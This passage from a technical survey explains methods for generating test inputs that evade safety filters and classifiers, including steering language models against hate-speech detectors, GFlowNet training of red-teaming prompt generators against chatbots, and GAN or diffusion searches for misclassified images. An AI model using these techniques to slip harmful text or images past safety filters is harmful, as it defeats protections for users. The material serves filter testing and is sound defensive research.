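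The selection itself also lowers the share. Suppose that GPT-3 writes 1,000 paraphrases and 800 of them still describe an injury. The filter misses 5% of the injurious ones and passes 75% of the harmless ones. Then 40 injurious and 150 harmless paraphrases get through, and 21% of what the labellers read is injurious, although 80% of what GPT-3 wrote was. In general, if a share a of the generated texts is harmful, the filter misses a share m of those, and it passes a share t of the harmless ones, the harmful share of the texts that pass is

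a·m / (a·m + (1 − a)·t).

This share falls as the filter improves. If the filter in the example missed only 1% of injuries, 8 (5%) of the 158 paraphrases that passed would be injurious. A low share can therefore mean that the filter is good, that the generator is bad at writing injuries, or both. The share also isn't a miss rate, which the tester can't calculate without knowing how many of the blocked texts were injurious, and nobody has read those.

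The method still saves labelling work. In the example, labellers read about five snippets for each miss they find, compared with 25 if they read everything. The tester must decide how long to keep sampling from each starting text. Redwood's quota made each snippet contribute a similar number of paraphrases, which helps variety. But it also required more attempts on snippets where the filter was strong, so the collection no longer showed where the filter fails most often.

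A second classifier can help choose the starting texts. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, ran a general safety check and a set of specialised rules on 100 conversations and found eight that only the general check flagged. A language model expanded these into 24 test conversations, which the program sorted into successful attacks, correct blocks and false alarms. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, did all the generating and judging, so its blind spots could affect every step.

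### Letting the filter's score steer each word

Generating whole texts and discarding most of them becomes wasteful when the filter passes very few. Hartvigsen and colleagues also tried using the filter while GPT-3 was still writing, with a method they called ALICE. For each candidate next token w, ALICE calculates

score(w) = λ_L · log p_LM(w | text so far) + λ_C · log p_CLF(wanted class | text so far, with w added).

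Here p_LM is the probability that the language model gives to w, and p_CLF is the probability that the filter gives to the class the tester wants it to choose. The weights λ_L and λ_C set how much each probability counts, and Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5 for both. The filter was HateBERT, a small classifier for abusive language.

ALICE used beam search. At each step, it extended each of the 10 best partial sentences with possible next tokens, scored the results, and kept the best 10, up to a length of 30 tokens. It could choose only from GPT-3's 100 most probable next tokens, because OpenAI's service did not return probabilities for the others. ALICE also excluded most words in the prompt to avoid copying the examples. Scoring every candidate takes up to 1,000 filter calls per token (10 partial sentences times 100 tokens), or up to 30,000 for a 30-token sentence.

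The method has two mirrored set-ups:

- To find misses, the tester prompts with toxic examples and steers towards words that raise the filter's probability for "harmless".
- To find false alarms, the tester prompts with harmless examples and steers towards words that raise its probability for "toxic".

In both cases the prompt and the filter steer the generated sentence in opposite directions. The tester hopes that the prompt will determine what the sentence means and that steering with the filter will affect only how the filter classifies it.

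In this example, a filter is meant to block negative restaurant reviews, and a tester is looking for ones it misses. The tester has prompted a language model with complaints. The sentence so far is "The soup was", and the model has four candidates for the next word. All the numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Next word | p_LM | p_CLF("not a complaint") | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
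|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.50 | 0.04 | −1.96 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.30 | −1.30 |
| memorable | 0.05 | 0.90 | −1.55 |
| lovely | 0.02 | 0.95 | −1.98 |

For "cold", the score is 0.5 · ln 0.25 + 0.5 · ln 0.30 ≈ −0.693 − 0.602 ≈ −1.30. Plain sampling would choose "awful" twice as often as "cold". ALICE ranks "cold" first and "memorable" second, so a beam of two would keep both.

If the model continues "The soup was memorable" with "for all the wrong reasons" and the filter still passes the sentence, the tester has found a miss, but if it continues with "and we'll be back", the filter is right to pass the praise. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Raising the filter's weight to 0.8 and lowering the model's to 0.2 makes the problem worse, because "memorable" then ranks first (−0.68) and "lovely" second (−0.82). Choosing the weights is the main decision in this method, because too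 little steering produces the same blunt complaints as plain sampling and too much produces compliments.

The filter also judges unfinished sentences. If the program adds up the scores of all the steps, as beam search normally does, a sentence that starts out sounding harmful loses points even if the filter would have wrongly passed the complete sentence. ALICE will therefore tend to miss such sentences.

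### Whether ALICE found errors or made the text milder

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested ALICE with two samples of statements. For the first, they generated two statements from each of 125 prompts (62 toxic and 63 harmless), one with ALICE and one without. The second was the random sample of 8,960 statements, about half of them from ALICE.

| | Plain sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| **125 prompts, each used both ways** | | |
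| From toxic prompts, judged toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| From harmless prompts, judged harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| All statements, fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| **8,960 random statements** | | |
| From toxic prompts, judged toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| From harmless prompts, judged harmless | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic statements, fooled HateBERT | 26.9% | 59.0% |
| Harmless statements, fooled HateBERT | 11.4% | 15.5% |

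The smaller sample suggests that steering made the text milder. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average toxicity of statements from toxic prompts fell from 3.75 to 2.97, and Hartvigsen and colleagues describe ALICE as effective at detoxifying text. They do not define "fooled" for this sample, so it is unclear whether ALICE also found more errors. If the term means that HateBERT disagreed with the prompt, a harmless statement from a toxic prompt would count as a success for ALICE when HateBERT correctly passed it. From toxic prompts, ALICE produced 37 statements that labellers did not judge toxic, and only 33 of all its statements fooled HateBERT. In principle, mild statements could account for most of its apparent success.

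In the larger sample, by contrast, ALICE's statements from toxic prompts were toxic more often than the plain ones, and its toxic statements evaded HateBERT more than twice as often. But the two groups of statements came from different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. The smaller sample avoids this problem, though it has only 62 toxic prompts. Chance alone is unlikely to explain its drop from 42 toxic statements to 25, so the two samples do seem to conflict.

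A third result indicates that HateBERT was making real mistakes on the statements from ALICE. The team measured how well HateBERT ranked toxic statements above harmless ones in a test set that people had checked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. HateBERT scored 0.72 on the plain statements and 0.44 on those from ALICE. If ALICE had only made statements harmless, the labels would have changed along with the text, and the score would not have fallen this much.

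Steering probably did both, and it can be worthwhile even when many statements turn out mild. If the smaller sample's toxicity rates are right, combining them with the larger sample's fooling rates gives about 24 real misses per 100 statements from toxic prompts for ALICE (0.403 × 0.590), compared with 18 for plain sampling (0.677 × 0.269). Using the larger sample's rates for both toxicity and fooling gives 39 and 16.

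Many of these mistakes were specific to HateBERT. A second classifier that wasn't used for steering scored 0.65 on the plain statements and 0.59 on ALICE's, a much smaller drop than HateBERT's. A tester examining a particular filter should therefore steer with that filter. ALICE also didn't produce the incoherent text that harder searches can produce. Its statements were considerably more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, than the plain ones were, as expected from a beam search that keeps only probable continuations.

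### Steering an argument

A text can be hostile without containing hostile words if it leads the reader to a hostile conclusion. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) generated such texts in *SoftHateBench* by steering the steps of an argument instead of individual words. They started with hateful posts from existing collections and had a language model extract each post's conclusion and the group it targeted. A beam search then worked backwards from the conclusion to two statements that would lead a reader to it, one expressing a widely shared value and the other making a claim about the group. The finished text contains only these two statements.

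A harmless version might imply that an office should get rid of its kettle. The text would say that wasting electricity costs everyone money and that the kettle is on all day, but leave the reader to draw the conclusion.

For each step of the argument, the search calculates log(effect / cost). The effect is high when a separate model classifies one statement as supporting the next, and the cost is high when the wording is surprising or repetitive. The search also drops any step that fails a safety filter. After human review, 4,745 texts remained. The team then made two subtler versions of each, one that replaces the group's name with a coded reference and another that hides the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation.

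Twelve classifiers and language models were tested on detecting the texts. Three annotators also read 500 texts of each generated kind and judged whether a hostile position could still be inferred. The last column of the table is the detection rate divided by the share of valid texts. This is the highest rate the systems could have achieved on valid texts, if they had detected only those.

| Kind of text | Average detected | Judged valid | Highest possible rate on valid texts |
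|---|---|---|---|
| Original hateful posts | 76.8% | – | – |
| Argument only | 43.5% | 85% | 51% |
| With coded reference | 32.9% | 76% | 43% |
| With hidden hostility | 21.2% | 64% | 33% |

As with ALICE, the texts that were hardest to detect were also the most likely to no longer fit their labels. This explains only part of the fall in detection, because even on the most generous assumption, the systems detected at most a third of the valid texts with hidden hostility.

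The filters differed greatly. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model detected 71.2% of the original posts but only 0.6% of the texts with hidden hostility. Qwen3Guard-4B detected more of the coded references (70.8%) than of the original posts (57.9%). It might recognise coded language, or it might block anything phrased that way. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains no harmless texts.

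### Training a generator to sample failures

Steering must be repeated for every sentence. A developer who needs many thousands of failures can instead train the generator to produce them without running the filter at every word. The usual approach is reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described in the previous section. On its own, it pushes the generator towards the single highest-scoring text.

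In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead used a method called a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to train a generator that writes each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If four texts have rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2, this generator writes them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, whereas one that maximises reward always writes the first.

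Their generator wrote prompts for chatbots, and the reward depended on how harmful a safety filter considered the chatbot's answers. To test the filter itself, a tester would replace this with a measure of how wrong the filter is. In either case the reward has two factors:

R(x) = (how well x succeeds)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where p_ref(x) is the probability that the original, untrained generator would write x, and β and γ set how much each factor counts. Apart from the exponent on p_ref, this is the same family of distributions as in the previous section.

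Training minimises the following quantity for each text, where p(x) is the generator's current probability of writing x and Z is a number that it learns along the way:

(log [Z · p(x) / R(x)])².

This loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z, that is, when the probability is proportional to the reward. In the example with four texts, Z should be 20, the sum of the rewards. Suppose the generator writes the text with a reward of 8 80% of the time and the text with a reward of 4 2% of the time. The loss is (ln 2)² = 0.48 for the first text and (ln 0.1)² = 5.3 for the second. Training therefore lowers the probability of the first text towards 40% and raises that of the second towards 20%. Training that only maximised reward would keep raising the probability of the first text towards 100%.

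Reward maximisation with a penalty for moving away from the original generator has, in theory, much the same optimum as GFlowNet training. In its common form, though, this method trains the generator only on texts it has just written. Once the generator has found one kind of text that works, it writes mostly that kind and gets no signal about the others. The GFlowNet loss can use texts from any source. Lee and colleagues stored earlier texts and kept training on them, and they also sampled new ones at varying temperatures. Training can therefore still raise the probability of a kind of text that the generator has stopped writing.

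The two exponents are hard to set. Too much weight on success produces word salad again, and too much on naturalness produces ordinary text that doesn't succeed. Lee and colleagues print three grammatical prompts with nearly equal success scores. The naturalness factor for the shortest was more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the other two, so the generator would almost never have produced the longer ones. To avoid this, they collected every text from training that exceeded a minimum on both measures and retrained the original generator on that collection, weighting each text equally. This took less than 5% of the training time. It gives up exact proportionality for a more even spread.

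Even so, the generator can settle on a few easy kinds of prompt. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) print three prompts from a GFlowNet that are all about finding out where somebody lives. To counter this, they periodically retrained the target chatbot to refuse the prompts found so far, which removed the reward for them, and then restarted the generator from its original state. Prompts from the new method succeeded in 31.28% of attempts against a chatbot trained to resist the plain GFlowNet's prompts. The plain GFlowNet's prompts succeeded in 0.07% of attempts against a chatbot trained to resist the new method's. The retraining added only 6% to the computation. A tester could do the same with a copy of a filter, but would have to run the later finds on the original filter too, since retraining may have introduced new mistakes in the copy.

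### Rewarding only real failures

Varied test texts are useful only if their labels are correct. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, alternately trained a generator and a filter called DuoGuard. The generator rewrites a labelled text, often in another language, and the new version keeps the original label. Training favours rewrites that the filter misclassifies over those it classifies correctly, and the filter learns from its mistakes. But if a rewrite of a harmful text is no longer harmful and the filter passes it, the old label makes this count as a misclassification, so training can favour that rewrite too. To limit this, the team used separate instructions for harmful and harmless texts and further checks on the data.

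*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes the same problem in generators that test detectors of hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. When the only reward was for fooling the detector, the generator could earn it by writing answers that contained no hallucination. The remedy was to give no reward unless a separate check confirmed that the answer really contained one. For a safety filter with score s(x), the corresponding reward would be

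r(x) = h(x) · (1 − s(x)),

where h(x) is 1 if a separate judge finds the text harmful and 0 otherwise. The generator can still exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge should be considerably more accurate than the filter.

The CHILLGuard project added a quality check. Its generator rewrote each text four times and scored each rewrite's quality from 1 to 5. Training favoured rewrites that scored at least 3 and that the filter misclassified, and it favoured them most strongly over well-written rewrites that the filter classified correctly. Yu and colleagues labelled the starting data by having four language models vote, with a fifth to break ties.

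On a test set of 51,745 Chinese texts, CHILLGuard reached an F1 of 89.77, a relative improvement of 15.92% over Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. CHILLGuard's training set and the test set came largely from the same pipeline, and the same models voted on the labels of both. Some of CHILLGuard's lead may therefore come from learning those models' definition of harm, which Qwen3Guard was not trained on.

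## Sampling test images near the decision boundary

The latent code of an image generator is a list of numbers that a tester can change by any amount, whereas steering a language model means choosing between separate words. A slight change in the code usually changes the image slightly. A tester who has the weights of both the generator and the classifier under test can also compute the gradient, which shows how much changing each number in the code would raise or lower the classifier's score. The tester can then move an ordinary generated image towards the decision boundary in small steps, instead of generating thousands of images and discarding most of them.

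Researchers have developed these methods mostly on classifiers that name the object in a picture, such as a digit or an animal. Almost none of the evidence comes from image safety filters, and several of the methods are harder to use on them.

### Searching the latent code

The 2018 attack by Song and colleagues uses a GAN that takes a latent code z and a class label y. Suppose the tester wants an image of a 7 that the classifier f reads as a 1. The tester fixes the label at 7, draws a random starting code z⁰, and then adjusts z to make the following loss as small as possible:

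L = L₀ + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester chooses.

- **L₀ = −log f(1 | g(z, 7))** is small when the classifier is confident that the image is a 1. This part produces the error.
- **L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)** is zero as long as each of the m numbers in the code stays within ε of its starting value, and it grows beyond that. It makes different starting codes lead to different images. Without it, the search might return the same 7 every time.
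- **L₂ = −log c(7 | g(z, 7))** is small when a second classifier c, which came with the GAN, still sees a 7. This part is meant to preserve the label.

Here are three stages of such a search, with invented numbers and both weights set to 1.

| Image | f's confidence in 1 | c's confidence in 7 | L₀ | L₁ | L₂ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image, a clear 7 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.92 |
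| A 7 with a short top bar | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| A plain vertical stroke | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.11 |

The search is more likely to return the second image. The third is not misclassified, because it really is a 1, and L₂ penalises it for that. This works only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not prove.

Small changes to the code are often enough because their effects add up. If the classifier's raw score is roughly a weighted sum of the m numbers in the code, the tester can nudge each number in the direction that lowers the score. With 100 numbers, weights of average size 0.5 and nudges of 0.1, the score drops by 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5. On the logistic scale, that can lower confidence from 92% to 8%.

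Song and colleagues tried the attack on two classifiers with certified defences. The stronger one came with a proof covering 94.2% of the images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits. For each of those images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), could alter the classifier's answer. An attack limited to such changes can therefore succeed on at most 5.8% of the images. For each digit, the researchers generated 1,000 images that this classifier got wrong, and showed each image to five crowd workers. By majority vote, the workers identified 88.8% of the images as the digit that the GAN had been asked for.

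The 5.8% is a limit on how many existing images an attacker can alter successfully, while the 88.8% is the share of the attack's finds that were real errors. The 88.8% is not the classifier's error rate, because the search kept only images that the classifier seemed to get wrong. The proof still holds, because it covers only the close neighbours of particular images, and a newly generated 7 is not a close neighbour of any of them.

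An attacker could also alter existing images more heavily. When Song and colleagues allowed changes of 0.2 per pixel, an ordinary attack succeeded against the same classifier 83.5% of the time. But people shown an altered image beside a real one picked out the altered one 87.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the GAN's images. Guessing would give 50%, so people could often tell the GAN's images from real ones too.

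Two results matter for anyone adapting the attack. Images kept their intended label much less often for some digits than for others, with only 57.3% of those meant as a 1 passing the vote, compared with 96.3% of those meant as an 8. The errors were also largely specific to the classifier under attack, much as ALICE's were to HateBERT. When Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on valid images that had all fooled one classifier, the five still labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly.

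This attack pushes inputs past the boundary because L₀ keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. To get inputs near the boundary, a tester has to reward closeness to it instead.

### Mixing two classes layer by layer

A classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes that could share a boundary, and many of those boundaries are of little interest. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) describes Mimicry, a tool that uses the classifier's confidences to choose the pair. Mimicry works with StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts the random code into a second code with several layers. The first few layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour.

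1. Mimicry generates an image of the chosen class and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier already gets it wrong, Mimicry draws another.
2. It looks up which class the classifier ranks second, and draws a code for that rival class.
3. It mixes the two codes separately in each layer l, as w′ₗ = κₗ·w⁰ₗ + (1 − κₗ)·wᵍₗ, where w⁰ is the original code, wᵍ is the rival's, and κₗ is the original's share.
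4. It tries many sets of shares, keeps those that bring the two confidences closest together, and varies them to produce the next set.

To compare mixtures, Mimicry calculates |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's confidences in the original class and the rival class. The result is zero when the two confidences are equal. A second objective favours mixtures whose shares differ from those of earlier mixtures, so that the search does not settle on a single set of shares. Mimicry needs the classifier's confidences but not its gradients, and it can switch to another rival class if the boundary between that class and the original is closer.

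Weißl and colleagues measure how far the result is from an ideal boundary point, where the original and rival classes each have a confidence of 0.5 and all others have 0. In this invented example, the original is a photographed house number 5, the rival class is 6, and the remaining confidence goes to a third digit.

| Share of the 5 in shape / texture / colour | Confidence in 5 | Confidence in 6 | Imbalance | Distance |
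|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

For the third mixture, the imbalance is 0.02 / 0.96 ≈ 0.02 and the distance is √(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.05. Mimicry would keep this mixture and continue searching for a closer one until it reached its limit of 15,000 classifier runs, because exact equality is practically unattainable. The distance is a useful check on the imbalance, since a smudge that scored 0.30 for both digits and 0.05 for each of the other eight would have an imbalance of zero but a distance of 0.32.

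Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two older tools on five image collections. Sinvad converts an existing image into a latent code, then adds random noise and recombines codes. DeepJanus redraws a simple image as lines between control points and moves the points, so it can't handle complex photographs. Mimicry's images were closer to the boundary than each older tool's on every collection where both were tested, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits could easily have been due to chance. About 20 people per collection then said which classes they could recognise in ten images from each tool.

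| Images | Valid: Mimicry | Valid: Sinvad | Valid: DeepJanus | Mimicry: original class seen | Mimicry: rival class seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Clothing | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| House numbers | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80.3% | 58.9% | – | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| Ten animal classes from ImageNet | 71.1% | 70.7% | – | 18.8% | 6.4% |

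An image is "valid" here if a person recognised any of the possible classes in it. On handwritten digits, people split almost evenly between the original class and its rival, much as the classifier did. If they also split on individual images, the classifier was right to be unsure and most of these images reveal no error. Mixing ImageNet animals such as a shark and a hen doesn't produce an animal halfway between them. People recognised something in the ImageNet images 71% of the time, but only about a quarter of all answers named either of the two classes that Mimicry had mixed.

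### Pulling codes towards the average

A tester can trade variety for recognisable images by pulling every latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ·(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and at ψ = 0 every image would be the same average image. Lowering ψ has an effect similar to lowering a language model's temperature. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) varied ψ between 1.0 and 0.5 while mixing classes as Mimicry does. For each setting, they collected 25 images on which the classifier's answer had just changed, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. The diversity figures are average perceptual differences between the valid images.

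| | ψ = 1.0 | ψ = 0.8 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, valid | 44% | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| Diversity | 0.194 | 0.215 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| Clothing, valid | 92% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Diversity | 0.240 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| Small photographs, valid | 52% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| Diversity | 0.424 | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.338 |

With 25 images per setting, the rise from 11 to 20 valid digits is probably real, but the rise from 13 to 17 valid photographs could be due to chance. A moderate pull also produced more valid errors from the same number of starting codes. On the photographs, Merabishvili and colleagues found 4.7 valid errors per 100 starting codes at ψ = 1.0 and 13.5 at ψ = 0.5.

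They also tried lowering ψ separately for each code, only as far as necessary. This recovered starting images that were unusable at ψ = 1.0 and often lay close to a boundary. It found 9.3 valid errors per 100 codes on the digits, compared with 4.4 for the best fixed setting, but did not help on the photographs. A simpler search lowers ψ without any mixing until the classifier's output changes. It found the most errors on clothing by far, 26.8 per 100, while mixing at its best setting did better on the other two collections. No default is obvious, so a tester would have to try several settings on a small batch first.

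### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate far more convincing photographs than these GANs, and a tester can steer them at every denoising step. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskyDiff, a method that does this. Its diffusion model is conditioned on a category name and an image embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the image's content. The embedding comes from CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings.

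In the first stage, RiskyDiff chooses promising embeddings before generating any images. It takes real images of the category, say cats, and calculates the mean and spread of their embeddings. It also trains a small network to predict from an embedding whether the classifier will misclassify the image. It then draws new cat embeddings at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and keeps only those for which the network predicts an error. The prediction can be rough because it only needs to improve the odds of finding an error.

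The second stage steers the generation. At each step, RiskyDiff estimates what the finished image x̂ will look like and calculates

S = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ · h(x̂)·y_text.

The first term, ℓ, is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier does not see the requested category y. The second is the product of the image's CLIP embedding h(x̂) and the embedding of the category's name, which is high when the image still looks like a cat to CLIP. RiskyDiff then shifts the model's noise estimate ε so that the next step raises S:

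ε′ = ε − s · √(1 − ᾱ) · ∇S / ‖∇S‖.

Here ∇S is the gradient of S, and dividing by its length leaves only its direction. The strength of the push is set by s, and ᾱ measures how much of the image has emerged from the noise, so the push is strongest early on.

Yu and colleagues compared RiskyDiff with two earlier diffusion methods. They generated 20,000 images per method across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and counted how often four classifiers failed to predict the requested category.

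| Classifier | RiskyDiff | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2% | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.5% | 65.1% | 12.5% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 70.8% | 53.5% | 23.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.4% | 68.9% | 11.4% |

These are error rates only if the images show what the tester asked for. Nobody labelled the images, so if RiskyDiff generated a tiger when asked for a cat and the classifier classified it as a tiger, the image counted as an error. Yu and colleagues criticise the two earlier methods for this fault and print examples of cat images from those methods that no longer look like cats.

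RiskyDiff's tuning experiments suggest how much this could matter. On a smaller collection, raising s from 1 to 10 increased the error rate from 8.6% to 40.2%, and at 50 it reached 73.8%. Above 20, the researchers noticed many more images that had lost their category, including an aeroplane that was hard to recognise. Making the CLIP term a thousand times stronger than usual cut the error rate from 40.2% to 15.9%. Some of the errors this removed may have been images of the wrong thing. But RiskyDiff fixes the total size of the push, so a stronger CLIP term also leaves less of it to mislead the classifier. The drop therefore doesn't show how many errors were false.

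Some indirect evidence suggests that many labels were right. When Yu and colleagues added the images to the training data under their requested labels, the classifiers improved. ResNet-50's accuracy on one collection of small photographs rose from 78.4% to 79.7%, while adding images from AdvDiff left it unchanged. Badly mislabelled images would probably lower accuracy.

### Retuning the generator for each image

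RiskyDiff steers the image at every denoising step, using a rough guess at the finished image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weißl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which corrects the generator only after the image is finished. HyNeA attaches a small side network to a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. At first the side network has no effect, so the model draws an ordinary image. HyNeA runs the classifier on this image, traces the result back through all the denoising steps, adjusts the side network's weights, and draws the image again. It repeats this until the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer, and starts over for each test image.

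HyNeA's loss has two parts, which are low when the classifier is wrong and when the pixels have changed little from the first image, respectively. HyNeA relies on small pixel changes to preserve the label because it has no equivalent of Song's second classifier or RiskyDiff's CLIP term.

On ten ImageNet classes, HyNeA made three classifiers give the wrong answer every time and needed an average of 17 to 25 classifier runs per image. Mimicry needed about 2,500 and succeeded for 82% to 95% of images. The difference in time was much smaller (64 to 98 seconds per image for HyNeA and 109 to 121 for Mimicry) because tracing an error back through a whole diffusion process is slow.

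Twenty people judged samples of these images and still saw the original class in 78.7% of cases for HyNeA, 28.7% for Mimicry and 46.3% for GIFTbench, a third tool that adds noise to a diffusion model's latent codes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mimicry, because Weißl and colleagues had replaced its usual goal of balanced confidences with HyNeA's goal of a wrong answer. Mimicry mixes in features of another class, and it will change the label more often when it has to mix in enough of them to cause a wrong answer. The sample was also small, with 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry and only four from GIFTbench.

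### Searching with prompts alone

All these methods need access to a generator's internals, and most need access to the classifier's internals too. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, by Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), describes a method that needs neither. The researchers used Google's text-to-image model Imagen without modifying it and searched for prompts instead of latent codes.

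They began with a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", generated images, and collected those that the classifier got badly wrong. They grouped similar failures together and had a captioning model describe them in a few short sentences. They then used each description as a new prompt and measured whether the classifier failed more often on the resulting images than on those from the plain prompt. They also tested the sentences one at a time to find out which mattered. For flies, the sentence that mattered was "it is on a flower", which often led the classifier to label the fly as a bee.

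The table gives the failure rates for ResNet-50 and the implied number of images per failure. The last two columns count only one particular wrong answer.

| Prompt | Any bad error | Images per error | One chosen error | Images per chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 910 | snow leopard, 0.00022% | 455,000 |
| with a green background | 0.64% | 160 | 0.0032% | 31,000 |
| Fly | 0.48% | 210 | bee, 0.0014% | 71,000 |
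| on a flower | 4.11% | 24 | 0.72% | 140 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 110 | chainlink fence, 0.00047% | 213,000 |
| in a net | 6.31% | 16 | 1.73% | 58 |

With plain prompts, finding one failure therefore took between about 100 and 900 images, each of which had to go through both Imagen and the classifier. Finding failures with a specific wrong label took far more. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images of Persian cats to find 20 that the classifier labeled as snow leopards. Once they had found the right sentence to use as a prompt, they needed far fewer images per failure for flies and crayfish, but the reduction was smaller for cats. Failures were rare partly because Imagen tends to draw typical examples. The same classifier failed on 16% of the real Persian cats in ImageNet's test set.

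Failures this rare are also easy to confuse with the generator's mistakes. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts, which is more often than the classifier failed on any of the three plain prompts. The sentences they discovered are more convincing, because the same weaknesses appeared in real photographs. The classifier labeled none of 30 photographs from a web search for crayfish as a chainlink fence, but it gave that label to four of 30 from a search for crayfish in nets.

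### What changes for a safety filter

A filter that only blocks or passes has one boundary, which simplifies the search. There is only one wrong answer, so the tester doesn't have to choose a rival class, and the resource-intensive last columns of the table above don't apply. The tester does have to match the search target to the filter's blocking threshold. With two classes, Mimicry's imbalance becomes |2p − 1|, where p is the filter's probability of harm, which is zero at p = 0.5. If the filter blocks at 0.1, the search should minimise |p − 0.1| instead. RiskyDiff and the attack by Song and colleagues would need a similar change, since both push images past the boundary.

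In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) use gradients to find the numbers in a StyleGAN code that, when changed, most reduce a classifier's confidence in the right digit. They then shift one of these numbers until the confidence falls to 0.50. Some shifts add noise to the digit, and others bend it or hide part of it. This simple search would be easy to adapt to a safety filter. The tester would stop at the filter's threshold and could see which visual feature had changed to bring the image there.

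The harder problem is that harmless images have no typical appearance. A generator prompted for a harmless image might produce a beach or an invoice, and mixing either with a street fight doesn't give a useful test image. The tester has to choose a harmless scene that closely resembles the street fight, such as a fight on a theatre stage.

The closest evidence for safety filters comes from binary classifiers of faces. Song and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted faces into male and female, and 91.1% of their images fooled it while crowd workers still saw the intended sex. Weißl and colleagues tested classifiers for ten attributes, such as glasses and smiling. HyNeA changed the classifier's prediction every time, but Mimicry did so only 1% of the time because the face generator had no classes to mix. However, nobody checked the labels of these faces. If HyNeA added glasses to a face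 and the classifier detected them, the image counted as a success even though the classifier was right. Similarly, a search for images that lower a violence filter's score can succeed by removing the violence.

Preventing this requires something that recognises violence independently of the filter, and for contested categories there may be no good candidate. Crowd workers' majority votes matched the official label for 99.6% of ordinary handwritten digits, so a second digit classifier has a clear standard to meet. The nearest equivalent for "graphic violence" is a second safety filter. If it learned from the same labels as the first, the two will tend to share their mistakes, and the search will find few of them. If it follows a different policy, the search will find images on which the policies differ. For example, if the filter under test allows film gore and the second one doesn't, the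 search will return plenty of film gore that the first filter passed correctly. RiskyDiff's CLIP term has a similar weakness, because "graphic violence" expresses a judgement rather than naming a thing, as "cat" does.

Access to the models limits the choice further.

| Method | What the tester changes | Needed from the filter | Needed from the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The latent code | Gradients | Weights |
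| Mimicry | Each class's share in each layer | Scores | Access to the layered code |
| RiskyDiff | The noise estimate at each step | Gradients | Weights |
| HyNeA | A side network | Gradients | Weights |
| Wiles and colleagues | The prompt | Decisions | Images only |

Only the last method works with commercial image generators, which usually refuse to produce harmful content or filter it out afterwards. The images that come back are a misleading sample. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 violent images and the provider's filter stops 950 of them. The tester's own filter works similarly and would miss 40 of the 1,000, but 30 of those 40 are among the 50 that come back. The tester would measure a miss rate of 60%, although the filter misses only 4% of all the violent images generated.

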